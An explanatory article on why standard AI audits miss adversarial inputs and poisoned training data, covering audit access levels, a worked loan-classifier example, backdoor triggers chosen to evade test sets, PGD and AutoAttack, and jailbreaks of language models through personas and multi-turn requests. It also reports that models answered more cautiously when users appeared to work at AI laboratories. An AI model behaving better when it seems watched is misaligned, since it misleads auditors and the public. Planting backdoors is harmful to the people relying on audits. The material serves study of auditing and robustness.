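# Limits of standard AI audits in detecting adversarial inputs and corrupted training data

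## What an AI audit checks and what its result claims

An AI audit is a structured assessment of an artificial intelligence (AI) system, or of its developer, against stated claims or criteria. The auditor reports the result to those who rely on it, who may be regulators, prospective customers, investors, insurers or the public. Auditors have examined systems for hiring, healthcare, criminal justice and consumer lending, as well as the large language models behind chatbots. Laws require some audits, but many others take place by agreement or on the auditor's initiative.

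In a typical audit, the auditor scores the system on sample inputs, compares the results across groups of people, reads the developer's documents and writes a report. This works well for faults that show up in ordinary use, but a system can pass with either of two faults that are harder to find. It may fail on an input chosen by an attacker, although it does well on nearly everything else. Or it may have been trained on data containing errors, or deliberate tampering, that hardly change its average score.

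### Who audits whom

Definitions of an AI audit vary with the purpose of the people writing them. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) surveys 341 academic audit studies along with the work of journalists, regulators, law firms and consultancies. It defines an audit as an independent assessment of an identified target against articulated expectations, with accountability as the aim. The developer's own employees can carry out an audit under this definition if they work independently of the engineers who built the system. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) covers the companies with the most capable models. It divides the auditor's work into evaluation, which measures the properties of a system or organisation, and verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true. For example, an auditor can measure an error rate through evaluation,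 but needs verification to check a claim that nobody outside the company could alter the training data, because scoring cannot establish whether that claim is true.

According to *Auditing of AI* (2024), an audit can examine a person, an organisation, a technical system or some combination of these. The paper also distinguishes functionality audits (the rationale behind decisions) from code audits (the source code) and impact audits (the effects of the outputs).

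Papers on AI auditing label auditors inconsistently, so the same firm can be "internal" in one paper and "external" in another. Birhane and colleagues would class a law firm that a lender pays to examine its lending model as an internal auditor, because it has a contract with the audit target. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) would class the same firm as external, and it uses "third-party" for auditors the audited organisation did not hire, such as regulators or journalists. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) calls a company's audit of its own product first-party, an audit by a contractual counterparty second-party, and an audit by an ostensibly independent body engaged for the purpose third-party. It is more useful to know who paid the auditor and what the auditor could see than which label the audit report uses.

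### How an audit proceeds

Birhane and colleagues describe four stages of an audit, in which the auditors decide what harm to look for, state the standard they will hold the system to, measure its performance, and communicate the result. An audit of a loan model used by Upstart, a US lending platform, has left an unusually full public record of these stages. Upstart uses machine learning to predict whether applicants will default. In 2020, two advocacy groups raised concerns that its use of educational data could disadvantage communities of colour, and they and Upstart agreed to appoint a law firm as independent monitor.

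For *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021), Relman Colfax tested the lending model for discriminatory effects. The firm did not examine marketing or loan servicing, and it excluded applicants who did not meet any partner bank's criteria. Upstart supplied data on applicants, including flags for each person's protected characteristics. Age group came from date of birth, while sex was estimated from first names and race from surnames and geography. Upstart used the same flags in its own tests, so the auditor depended on the audited company's data to identify protected groups.

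A loan model learns from training data, in this case records of past loans, each labelled with its outcome. The training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its predictions fit the labels. To estimate how often the model will err on new applicants, the developer or auditor keeps some labelled records out of training. These records are the test set, and the error rate is the fraction of them that the model predicts wrongly.

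An average can hide poor treatment of a particular group, so auditors also compare subgroups. Relman Colfax ran the model on applicants from the first quarter of 2021 and divided the approval rate of each protected group by that of a comparison group. The firm treated a ratio below 0.90 as a practically significant disparity. The ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90. Women also had a lower approval rate than men, but their ratio was above 0.90.

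Auditors review documents as well as quantitative results. In a 2020 letter to Upstart, the CFPB, the US regulator of consumer finance, listed periodic model documentation, reports on how the model's performance changed over time, and tests of predictive accuracy and adverse impact by group. Auditors can also work from a checklist, such as the one for machine-learning systems from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024), which divides a system's life cycle into three stages. With language models, auditors usually also test by hand, typing in requests that they suspect may draw out harmful behaviour.

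Auditors largely decide what form their final report takes. *Audit Cards* (2025) recommends that they state who they are, what they examined, what access and resources they had, who chose and paid them, and under what conditions the result goes out of date. In September 2026, Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that there was still no standard for what a rigorous audit of the most powerful models involves.

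Suppose a lender's classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories, here "will repay" and "will not repay") passes an audit of this kind. The lender trained it on 200,000 past loans and claims an error rate below 10 per cent. The auditors test it on 10,000 other loans and it gets 800 wrong, which is 8 per cent, with a sampling margin of about half a percentage point either way. It approves 60 per cent of the 8,000 applicants in the majority group and 57 per cent of the 2,000 in the minority group, a ratio of 0.95. The auditors find the documents in order. They also enter a few dozen odd applications by hand and see nothing alarming. They report that they found no failure.

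### Perturbation, corruption and backdoor

Whether someone could make this classifier fail on purpose depends on what they want, know and can change. Security researchers therefore start by stating these things in a threat model. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sorts attackers' goals into disrupting a service, forcing wrong outputs and extracting private information. It lists six capabilities, including control over some of the training data, control over the finished model's inputs, and permission to send queries. One threat model for the loan classifier is an applicant who wants approval, knows nothing about the model's weights and can change only the fields she fills in. Another is an employee of a data supplier who can add records to the training data but never touches the system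 afterwards. An audit that protects the lender against the applicant may not protect it against the employee.

The applicant uses an adversarial perturbation, which is a small change to an input, chosen to make a deployed model err. Vassilev and colleagues cite altered images that led vision systems to mistake stop signs for speed-limit signs. In the loan case, the applicant slightly adjusts a few entries and the prediction flips to "will repay", though her finances are the same. A model can have this weakness even if its developer was careful and honest, in which case an auditor has no tampering to find.

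Data corruption occurs before or during training. The term covers any accidental or deliberate fault in the data used to train or test a model, such as sabotage or a supplier's software mixing up two columns. Data poisoning is deliberate corruption, in which someone inserts or modifies training records to change what the model learns. Training on faulty data affects the model's weights, so the model may make errors even on inputs that nobody has altered.

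A backdoor, which combines the two, is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. The attacker corrupts the training data so that the model learns to associate the trigger with the output the attacker wants, and later presents an input that contains it. In an image classifier, the trigger might be a small square of white pixels; in the loan classifier, it might be an unusual combination of entries that always leads to approval. Vassilev and colleagues describe backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that need control of both the training data and the inputs in use, although an attacker who controls the training code can also plant one. They add that the trigger has to be rare in normal operation, or it would disturb the model's ordinary performance and make users suspicious. The attacker therefore has a reason to choose a trigger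 that an ordinary test set will not contain.

### What each kind of access allows

An auditor's access determines which of these faults they can look for. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes four main kinds of access. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible outputs. White-box access lets the auditor see the weights, the activations (the intermediate values the model computes for a given input) and the gradients (how much the output would shift with a small change in each input or weight). It also lets the auditor fine-tune the model, which means training it further. Outside-the-box access covers training data, code, documentation and the developer's internal test results.

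The table condenses the one in which Casper and colleagues match tests to access.

| Test | Black-box | Grey-box | White-box | Outside-the-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring on a test set | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Manual attacks | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Attacks developed on another model and carried over | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Attacks guided by output probabilities | no | yes | yes | no |
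| Attacks guided by gradients | no | no | yes | no |
| Study of the model's internal workings | no | no | yes | no |
| Fine-tuning to bring out dormant behaviour | no | no | yes | no |
| Examination of training data | no | no | no | yes |
| Use of source code | no | no | no | yes |

Each kind of access in the first three columns includes the tests of the one before it. Outside-the-box access is separate. An auditor who has every weight of the loan classifier still cannot read the 200,000 loan records behind it, and the records alone are not enough to run the model. Casper and colleagues also describe an intermediate kind of access, "de facto white-box" access, in which the auditor can run any computation on the model through an interface but cannot copy the weights.

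Terms such as "white-box" can also describe what an attacker knows. In the taxonomy of Vassilev and colleagues, a white-box attacker knows the training data as well as the model. A white-box auditor, as Casper and colleagues use the term, may therefore know less than the white-box attacker the audit is supposed to anticipate.

People disagree about how much access auditors should have. Casper and colleagues found that recent outside audits of leading proprietary systems had, as far as is publicly known, relied on black-box access and limited documentation. The invented loan audit is of this type, and its auditors used the types of access in the top two rows of the table.

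### The inference from a passed audit

A customer who reads that the loan classifier passed will probably reason like this:

1. The auditors found no failure.
2. Had there been a failure, they would probably have found one.
3. So the system is probably sound.

Premise 1 is a matter of record. Premise 2 does the work, and a short calculation shows how much. Let $p$ be the probability, before the audit, that the system has a fault of a given kind. Let $s$ be the audit sensitivity, the probability that the audit reports a fault of that kind when the fault is present. If the auditors never report a fault that is absent, the probability that the fault is there even though they reported nothing is

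$$P(\text{fault} \mid \text{nothing reported}) = \frac{p(1-s)}{1-ps}.$$

If the suspected chance of a problem is 10 per cent before an audit, a clean report from an audit with a sensitivity of 0.9 lowers it to about 1.1 per cent. If the sensitivity is zero, the chance stays at 10 per cent, regardless of the report's length.

The same audit can have very different sensitivities $s$ to different faults. If the loan classifier's true approval rate for minority applicants were only 0.80 times the majority's, samples of 2,000 and 8,000 people would almost certainly give a measured ratio below 0.90. For that fault $s$ is close to 1, so the clean result is strong evidence against it. Suppose instead that the classifier contains a backdoor whose trigger appears by chance in one ordinary application in a million. The chance that the 10,000 test loans include such an application is about 1 per cent,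 and if one did appear, it would add at most one error to the 800 the auditors already expect. The sensitivity is then below 0.01, and passing the audit lowers a 10 per cent suspicion of a backdoor only to 9.9 per cent or slightly more.

No such figure is available for perturbations, because the auditors tried a few dozen altered inputs that occurred to them instead of drawing a random sample. Casper and colleagues consider black-box methods unreliable for finding adversarial inputs and backdoors. They argue that there are so many possible inputs that evaluators have to guess which ones are relevant. Without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about the inputs the auditor did not send. A language model's answers may also depend on who appears to be asking. Krywko describes work at Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, whose researchers kept the tasks the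 same and varied the identity they presented to the model. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work at an AI laboratory. An auditor who gives that impression may therefore see better behaviour than the public will.

Careful auditors can object that they never assert step 3, and Relman Colfax did not. Its *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), the last of the firm's four reports, records no quantitative evidence that the model's input variables served as close proxies for race, national origin, sex or age. But the firm declined to conclude that the model contained no proxies, because machine-learning models can combine inputs into new internal variables, and its method could not tell whether any of those combinations predicted a protected characteristic. In the terms used above, the firm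 told readers that it could not vouch for premise 2 for that fault. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to go further and attach explicit assumptions, expiry conditions and a level of assurance to their findings, since a change to the system can make an accurate conclusion misleading within days or weeks. Such caveats help people who read the whole report, but do little for a customer who learns only that the lender passed.

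A defender of ordinary audits could also argue that few people would bother to plant a backdoor in a loan model, and may well be right. If $p$ is 1 per cent, step 3 is true of backdoors, but it was just as true before the audit. When the audit's sensitivity to backdoors is below 0.01, a clean report adds almost no evidence for step 3.

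## Why test-set accuracy does not measure resistance to chosen inputs

In the invented loan audit, the classifier erred on 8 per cent of 10,000 test loans, which is a good estimate of its error rate on similar loans. That estimate does not apply to an applicant who adjusts her entries until the prediction flips, because her applications are not like the test loans. She might succeed on almost every application or on very few, and the lender cannot tell which from the test score.

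### Ordinary risk and adversarial risk

Call the classifier $h$, an input $x$ and its correct label $y$, and suppose that pairs $(x, y)$ arrive in ordinary use according to some fixed distribution. The ordinary risk of $h$ is the probability that it gets such a pair wrong:

$$R(h) = \Pr\big[h(x) \neq y\big].$$

The error rate on a test set estimates this number. The adversarial risk is the probability that somebody could make $h$ wrong by changing the input slightly:

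$$R_\varepsilon(h) = \Pr\big[\text{some } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon \text{ gives } h(x+\delta) \neq y\big].$$

Here $\delta$ is a list of changes, one for each feature of the input, and $\|\delta\|$ is its size. Researchers usually measure size by the largest change to any one feature (the maximum norm) or by the square root of the sum of the squared changes (the Euclidean norm). The limit $\varepsilon$ comes from the threat model and must be small enough that the correct label stays the same. Robust accuracy is $1 - R_\varepsilon(h)$.

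*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) uses a more general version that replaces the count of errors with a loss function, which scores how wrong a prediction is. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss. The paper proposes taking the largest loss that any permitted change to each input can cause, and minimizing the average of those losses.

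An attacker can always leave an input unchanged, so the adversarial risk $R_\varepsilon(h)$ is at least as large as the ordinary risk $R(h)$, and a classifier with a poor test score is also easy to attack. But $R(h)$ gives no useful upper bound on $R_\varepsilon(h)$, because adversarial risk also depends on how far each input is from the classifier's decision boundary, while the test score depends only on which side the input falls.

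### A linear example

An example classifier has 10,000 features, the number of pixels in a 100 by 100 greyscale image. It multiplies each feature by a weight of +1 or −1, adds up the results and accepts the input if this score is positive. One input scores 200. The threat model allows an attacker to change every feature by up to 0.05.

Suppose someone moves each feature up or down by 0.05 by coin toss. Most of the 10,000 contributions cancel. Their sum has a standard deviation of $0.05 \times \sqrt{10{,}000} = 5$, so the score stays close to 200. A score below zero would require a shift of more than 40 standard deviations. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent terms, this has probability at most $e^{-800}$, or about $10^{-347}$.

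An attacker who knows the weights can choose the direction of each change instead of flipping coins. She lowers every feature with a weight of +1 and raises every feature with a weight of −1, so every change lowers the score. The score falls by $0.05 \times 10{,}000 = 500$, from 200 to −300, and the decision flips. Changes of just over 0.02 per feature would have been enough.

Suppose that scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 100, and that the mean is 200 for inputs that should be accepted and −200 for inputs that should be rejected. The classifier then errs on 2.3 per cent of inputs. The attacker can flip every correct decision whose score is within 500 of zero, which makes the adversarial risk 99.9 per cent. If an auditor adds the coin-toss changes to every test input and measures the error rate again, it is still 2.3 per cent.

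With $n$ features and weights of ±1, the aligned shift is $\sqrt{n}$ times the standard deviation of the random one. That is 100 times in this example, but only about 5.5 times for a loan form with 30 fields. The largest shift among a few thousand random changes to such a form would usually be more than half of the worst possible shift, so random testing is more reasonable for short forms than for images.

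### What a run of passes proves

Running more tests of the same kind does not close the gap. Suppose an auditor runs $n$ independent tests and sees no failure at all. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of $n$ passes in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for $p$ gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

so the auditor can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about $3/n$. After 10,000 clean tests the limit is 0.03 per cent.

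This bound only holds for inputs drawn in the same way as the tests. An attacker searches for inputs that cause failures, so the bound doesn't cover them, just as it doesn't cover a backdoor's rare trigger. In the linear example, an auditor could apply 10,000 coin-toss changes to the input that scores 200 and see no flips. The auditor could then correctly conclude that fewer than 0.03 per cent of such changes would flip it, but an attacker would still succeed at the first attempt.

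The auditor could instead run an attack algorithm on $n$ randomly chosen inputs. If no attack succeeds, the bound applies to the model's failure rate under that algorithm, but not under a better one.

### The first findings

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a neural network misclassify it. They found a barely visible one for every image they tried, on every network they studied. Two of these were small networks that read handwritten digits and had test error rates of about 1.5 and 1.6 per cent. Changes of typically about 0.06 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced their accuracy on the training images to zero. Larger random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1, caused no errors in either network. They concluded that the misclassified inputs lie in small pockets that random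 sampling around an image is unlikely to hit.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that deep networks are vulnerable because they are too close to linear, not because they are too irregular, as one early guess held. Their reasoning underlies the example above. If the weights have average size $m$, aligned changes of size $\varepsilon$ to $n$ features shift the score by $\varepsilon m n$, which grows with the number of features even though each change stays the same size. They tested this on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6 per cent. Aligned changes of 0.25 per pixel raised the error rate to 99 per cent, although people could still read the digits.

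The same method produced an error rate of 89.4 per cent in a neural network. Training that kind of network on randomly altered digits left the rate almost unchanged, at 86.2 or 90.4 per cent depending on the type of noise, while training on digits with the aligned changes lowered it to 17.9 per cent. Goodfellow and colleagues explained that random noise does not tend to line up with the weights, so adding it often does not make an example harder for the network.

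The linear example proves that an accurate classifier can be easy to attack, but it does not explain every successful attack on deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its adversarial version usually lie in different linear regions of the network, and that the network is less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives a firmer theoretical basis for the distinction between random noise and adversarial changes, for linear and quadratic classifiers with many features.

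Mądry and colleagues measured the gap on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. After ordinary training, their larger network classified 95.2 per cent of the 10,000 test images correctly. An attack that could change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255 reduced accuracy to 3.5 per cent. The ordinary risk was therefore about 4.8 per cent, and the adversarial risk was at least 96.5 per cent, since a stronger attack might have caused more errors. A weaker, one-step attack with the same limit left accuracy at 32.7 per cent, so an auditor who used only that attack would have overstated the network's resistance about ninefold.

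### Noise, blur and weather

An auditor can also test on damaged inputs that nobody chose with the model in mind. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built a widely used test of this kind, ImageNet-C, from the photographs in ImageNet, a large labelled collection. They applied 15 kinds of corruption, including random noise, motion blur, snow, fog and heavy file compression, each at five levels of severity. They define corruption robustness as

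$$\mathbb{E}_{c}\big[\Pr[h(c(x)) = y]\big],$$

the accuracy on corrupted images, averaged over the corruptions $c$. This is harder than an ordinary test set, but it is still an average. No corruption in it depends on the weights of the model under test.

The benchmark measures how much accuracy a network loses when images are corrupted, which ordinary test accuracy does not show. Hendrycks and Dietterich compared ResNet-50 with AlexNet, an older network. ResNet-50 had a much lower error rate on clean images, 23.9 per cent against 43.5, and its overall error on corrupted images was about three quarters of AlexNet's. But they found hardly any progress from AlexNet to the ResNet family in how much accuracy the networks lost because of the corruptions. That loss matters to anyone buying a camera system that has to work in fog.

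The result depends on which corruptions are on the list and how the tester applies them. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) offers a different list, meant to be closer to what systems meet in real applications. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a survey, quotes critics who think ImageNet-C often underestimates robustness, because it treats each corruption as unforeseen even when a deployed system would meet the same one repeatedly.

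Training on similar damage creates the opposite danger. According to *Suppress and Diversify* (2026), the dominant way to improve corruption robustness is data augmentation, or training on artificially altered copies of the data. Hendrycks and Dietterich discouraged training on the benchmark's own corruptions because they wanted to measure how models cope with unfamiliar ones.

A model can score well on images with common changes and still fail under attack. Hendrycks and Dietterich tested Adversarial Logit Pairing, a defence that attackers had already bypassed. The defence still brought substantial gains on their benchmark ImageNet-P, which measures whether predictions stay stable under small everyday changes such as a slight tilt.

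### Would better noise tests reveal the weakness?

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, objected that researchers had distinguished too sharply between random changes to an image and changes chosen by an attacker. Given how many errors image classifiers make on noisy images, one should expect other errors very close to the clean image. An auditor could infer those errors from the noise test without running an attack.

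For a linear classifier this inference is exact. Add normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every feature, and let $\mu$ be the share of noisy copies that the classifier gets wrong. The Euclidean distance from the clean input to the nearest error is then

$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Ford and colleagues give the case of $\sigma = 0.1$ and an error rate of 1 per cent, which puts the nearest error at a distance of about 0.23. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 features (32 by 32 pixels in three colours), so a typical noisy copy lies about 5.54 from the original. An error rate that looks small, on copies more than 20 times further away, therefore implies an adversarial example close by.

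The same method works on the linear example above, where noise of 0.05 per feature revealed nothing. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 shifts the score by about 100 and flips the classification of the input that scores 200 in 2.3 per cent of trials, so 10,000 trials would produce about 230 errors. The formula then correctly gives a distance of 2, and the auditor needs only black-box access.

Neural networks are not linear, but Ford and colleagues found that several classifiers for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet came close to the formula. They also used the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about normal distributions that makes no assumption about the model. If the error rate in noise is $\mu$ (below one half), at least half of the noisy images lie within $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error. This distance is measured from the noisy images, though, whereas an attacker would start with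 the clean image. They then tested several published defences that later work had shown to be ineffective, and found that none had improved accuracy in noise. The inventors could have spotted the problem by running this simple check.

So a high error rate in noise is a good warning sign. A low one is much harder to interpret, partly for a reason the linear case shows. An auditor might have either the classifier with 10,000 weights of ±1 or one with a single weight of 100 that ignores every other feature. If both give an input a score of 200, normally distributed noise flips them equally often, because the spread of the score depends only on the sum of the squared weights, which is the same for both. She therefore cannot determine which one she has from any amount of this noise testing. But an attacker who can change each feature by 0.05 can shift the score by 500 in the first classifier and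 by only 5 in the second.

Ford and colleagues also reported exceptions. A digit classifier that Mądry and colleagues had trained against attacks resisted small chosen changes better but did no better on noisy images. Training against attacks also reduced a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on the most severe contrast corruption from about 85 per cent to about 55 per cent.

Later work has mostly sharpened the case against relying on noise. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, considered an input at distance $\varepsilon$ from a flat decision boundary and random changes drawn uniformly from a ball of radius $\delta$ around it (here $\delta$ is a length). They proved that such a change crosses the boundary with probability at most

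$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{\varepsilon^2}{\delta^2}\right)^{n/2}.$$

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 features. Suppose the classifier's decision boundary is flat near the image, and random changes are drawn uniformly from all those up to twice the size of the smallest adversarial change. The probability that a random change causes a misclassification is then below $10^{-192}$.

They then checked real networks. For each image they looked for a small successful attack. If they found one, they tried 2,000 random changes of up to 2, 5 or 10 times its size and recorded whether any of them caused an error. The table gives their results, using ImageNet validation images in the last two rows and test images in the rest. In the first three rows, each network only had to tell two classes apart, and the figures are medians over several pairs of classes.

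| Images (network) | Features | Attackable | Flipped by noise, up to 2× | Up to 5× | Up to 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 784 | 53% | 0.09% | 13% | 57% |
| German traffic signs | 2,700 | 77% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 90% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 41% |
| ImageNet (ResNet50) | 150,528 | 94% | not measured | not measured | 2.5% |
| ImageNet (VGG19) | 150,528 | 97% | not measured | not measured | 1.4% |

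The noise columns list shares of the attackable images. An auditor who ran the smallest of these noise tests 2,000 times on each of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images would see about 15 images flip, although an attacker could flip about 9,000.

The results for the largest noise are more favourable to Ford and colleagues. For CIFAR-10, the flat-boundary bound at ten times the attack size is about one in ten million per try, so 2,000 tries should flip fewer than one image in 5,000, but they flipped two in five. The boundaries may curve, or the attack algorithm may not have found the nearest errors. Either way, large noise is a better detector on these small images than the theorem alone suggests. On ImageNet photographs, which have about 50 times as many features, it still missed more than 97 per cent of the attackable images.

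In one theoretical case, noise tests fail completely. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) studies linear regression with normally distributed features, where a model must withstand all but a small fraction of random changes. As the number of features grows, the gap between performance under this requirement and ordinary performance shrinks to zero, however small the fraction, but the gap between ordinary and adversarial performance does not vanish.

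If noise errors and adversarial errors had one cause, training that reduces noise errors should reduce both. The evidence is mixed. Ford and colleagues found moderate gains in adversarial robustness from training on noisy images. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) found a much larger effect on an artificial visual task. Ordinary errors occurred near the true class boundary, while adversarial errors occurred almost everywhere. Restricting the attacker to images that could really occur in the task cut adversarial errors by 90 per cent, and training with noise had a similar effect. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) describes adding noise inside the network instead. Noise modelled on the network's responses to noisy images protected it about as well as noise modelled on its responses to attacks, at least when the attacker had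 white-box access. Noise modelled on other everyday image changes helped less.

Other studies found almost no benefit from training with random changes. Sutton and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with large random changes. Accuracy dropped a lot, but susceptibility to attack did not drop significantly. *Adversarially Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection Through Diffusion Model* (2024) covers two systems that find defective products in photographs, both trained with noise that was often larger than the attack. The measure is AUC, where 100 means the system ranks every defective item above every sound one and 50 is chance. The two systems averaged 99.2 and 97.8 across four categories on clean images, and 0.45 and 2.7 under attack.

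An auditor with only black-box access should probably still run noise tests, using large amounts of noise. A high error rate is evidence of a weakness that she could not have found on clean inputs, though a low one shows only how the system handles noise.

### When the input is text

Researchers could agree on what counted as a small change to an image, but they have no agreed measure for changes to a language model's input. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that this is one of several reasons why attacks on language models are harder to study.

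The number of words an attacker changes is a poor measure of whether the correct answer stays the same. A limit on changed words would allow an attacker to insert "not" into a question, which changes one word and can reverse the correct answer. It would also exclude many changes that an attacker would use, such as a thorough paraphrase, which changes nearly every word but leaves the answer as it was. Rando and colleagues observe that researchers almost always drop the limit and let the attacker write anything.

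When an attacker does not have to stay close to an original input, adversarial risk is no longer a rate. The question is whether any text exists that makes the model respond in a way its developer meant to rule out. Averages over test prompts are poor evidence about this. If an auditor draws 10,000 prompts from a chatbot's ordinary traffic and finds no harmful answer, the $3/n$ bound puts the rate for such traffic below 0.03 per cent. That would still allow nearly 3,000 harmful answers a day on a service that handles ten million prompts. But someone who wants a harmful answer will not pick prompts at random from ordinary traffic. Rando and colleagues report that people still find the worst inputs more successfully than automated methods do, often by giving the model a persona or spreading a request over several turns of conversation.

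Random misspellings would be a rough text equivalent of ImageNet-C. Such a test is useful for measuring how well a model handles careless typing, but an attacker is not limited to typing errors.

Whether an answer is harmful, unlike whether an image is labelled correctly, is partly a matter of judgement, and evaluators often leave that judgement to another language model. If the judging model misses half of the harmful answers at random, a run of 10,000 prompts with no recorded failures puts an upper bound of 0.06 per cent on the true failure rate, instead of 0.03. If an attack fools the judging model as well as the model under test, which Rando and colleagues consider a real possibility, the auditor may record no failures however often the attack works.

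Even ordinary risk is harder to estimate for language models. Developers train them on much of the internet and rarely publish exactly what they used, so an auditor often cannot tell whether the test questions were in the training data.

Rando and colleagues also discuss one way in which language models might be easier to secure than image classifiers. A chatbot only has to avoid certain outputs in any context, whereas a classifier has to give the right answer for every image. But a chatbot that refuses every request meets that goal and is useless, so the auditor also has to measure usefulness over an open-ended range of tasks. Image classifiers presented a clearer problem, with an agreed limit on the size of perturbations and a simple measure of success, yet Rando and colleagues still described resistance to small perturbations as largely unsolved after a decade of work.

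## Robustness tests: attacks, adaptive attacks and certificates

Nobody can compute a model's robust accuracy by trying every change that the threat model allows. If each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image can move up to 8 steps up or down on the scale from 0 to 255, each value has as many as 17 options, which allows up to about $10^{3780}$ versions of the image. Auditors therefore find an upper bound on robust accuracy by attacking the model, or a lower bound by proving that certain inputs are safe.

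An attack gives an upper bound. If 70 of 100 images are still classified correctly after the attack, robust accuracy on those images is at most 70 per cent, because a better attack might flip some of the 70. A certificate is a proof that no change within a stated size alters the model's output on a given input, and it gives a lower bound. If the model classifies 40 of the 100 images correctly and each has a certificate, robust accuracy is at least 40 per cent. It may be higher, since the model may also resist attack on images for which nobody has found a proof. For the same images and the same threat model,

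$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{accuracy under attack}.$$

An auditor who runs several attacks should count only the images that the model classifies correctly under all of them, as Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) recommend in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. For example, two attacks might each leave 60 of 100 images correctly classified. If the attacks flip entirely different images, the model classifies only 20 correctly under both, and the upper bound on its robust accuracy is 20 per cent instead of 60.

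### Projected gradient descent

Most robustness tests use some version of projected gradient descent (PGD), the attack that Mądry and colleagues used to train and test their networks. The tester needs white-box access, a limit $\varepsilon$ on the size of changes, and a loss function $L$. When $\varepsilon$ limits the change to each input value separately, the test runs as follows for each image $x$ with label $y$:

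1. Start from a random image $x_0$ within the permitted changes.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss, which shows for each input value whether raising it or lowering it would increase the loss.
3. Move every value by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction that increases the loss.
4. If a value is now more than $\varepsilon$ from its original, move it back to the limit. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, then check whether the model misclassifies the result.

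Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, write steps 2 to 4 as

$$x_{i+1} = \mathrm{Proj}\big(x_i + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x} L(x_i, y))\big).$$

PGD finds the worst permitted input for the linear classifier with 10,000 weights of ±1. The gradient has the same signs everywhere, so with $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and steps of 0.01, every feature reaches its worst permitted value within ten steps, and the score drops by the full 500. In a neural network, the gradient changes as the image changes. PGD may then stop at an image from which no small step increases the loss, even though a worse image exists elsewhere within the limit, so accuracy under PGD is only an upper bound on accuracy against the worst permitted images.

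The bound also depends on the tester's choices. Athalye and colleagues ran each attack until it stopped improving, which took between 100 and 10,000 steps. A developer who runs ten steps, or picks a poor step size, will report a higher robust accuracy for the same model.

### AutoAttack and the RobustBench leaderboard

AutoAttack removes most of these choices. It is a fixed set of white-box and black-box attacks, including Square Attack, a random search that needs only the model's output scores, and a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. Every model is tested with the same attacks, so testers can compare the results.

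RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses AutoAttack to rank image classifiers. *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced it, reports that a large study found AutoAttack improved on almost all of the robustness evaluations in the original publications. The organisers try to exclude defences that only stop gradient-based attacks from working, and they invite outsiders to submit stronger attacks on the listed models. The leaderboard therefore has two columns for robust accuracy, one for AutoAttack and one for the lowest figure anyone has obtained.

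The table shows some of the entries for CIFAR-10 in April 2026, with changes of up to 8/255 per colour value.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Lowest known |
|---|---|---|---|
| First place, trained with 300 million extra synthetic images | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| Second place (MeanSparse) | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| Stable Neural ODE | 93.73% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| Method of Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% | 44.04% |
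| Small network with certificates | 44.73% | 32.64% | 32.64% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 79.28% | 18.50% | 7.40% |
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

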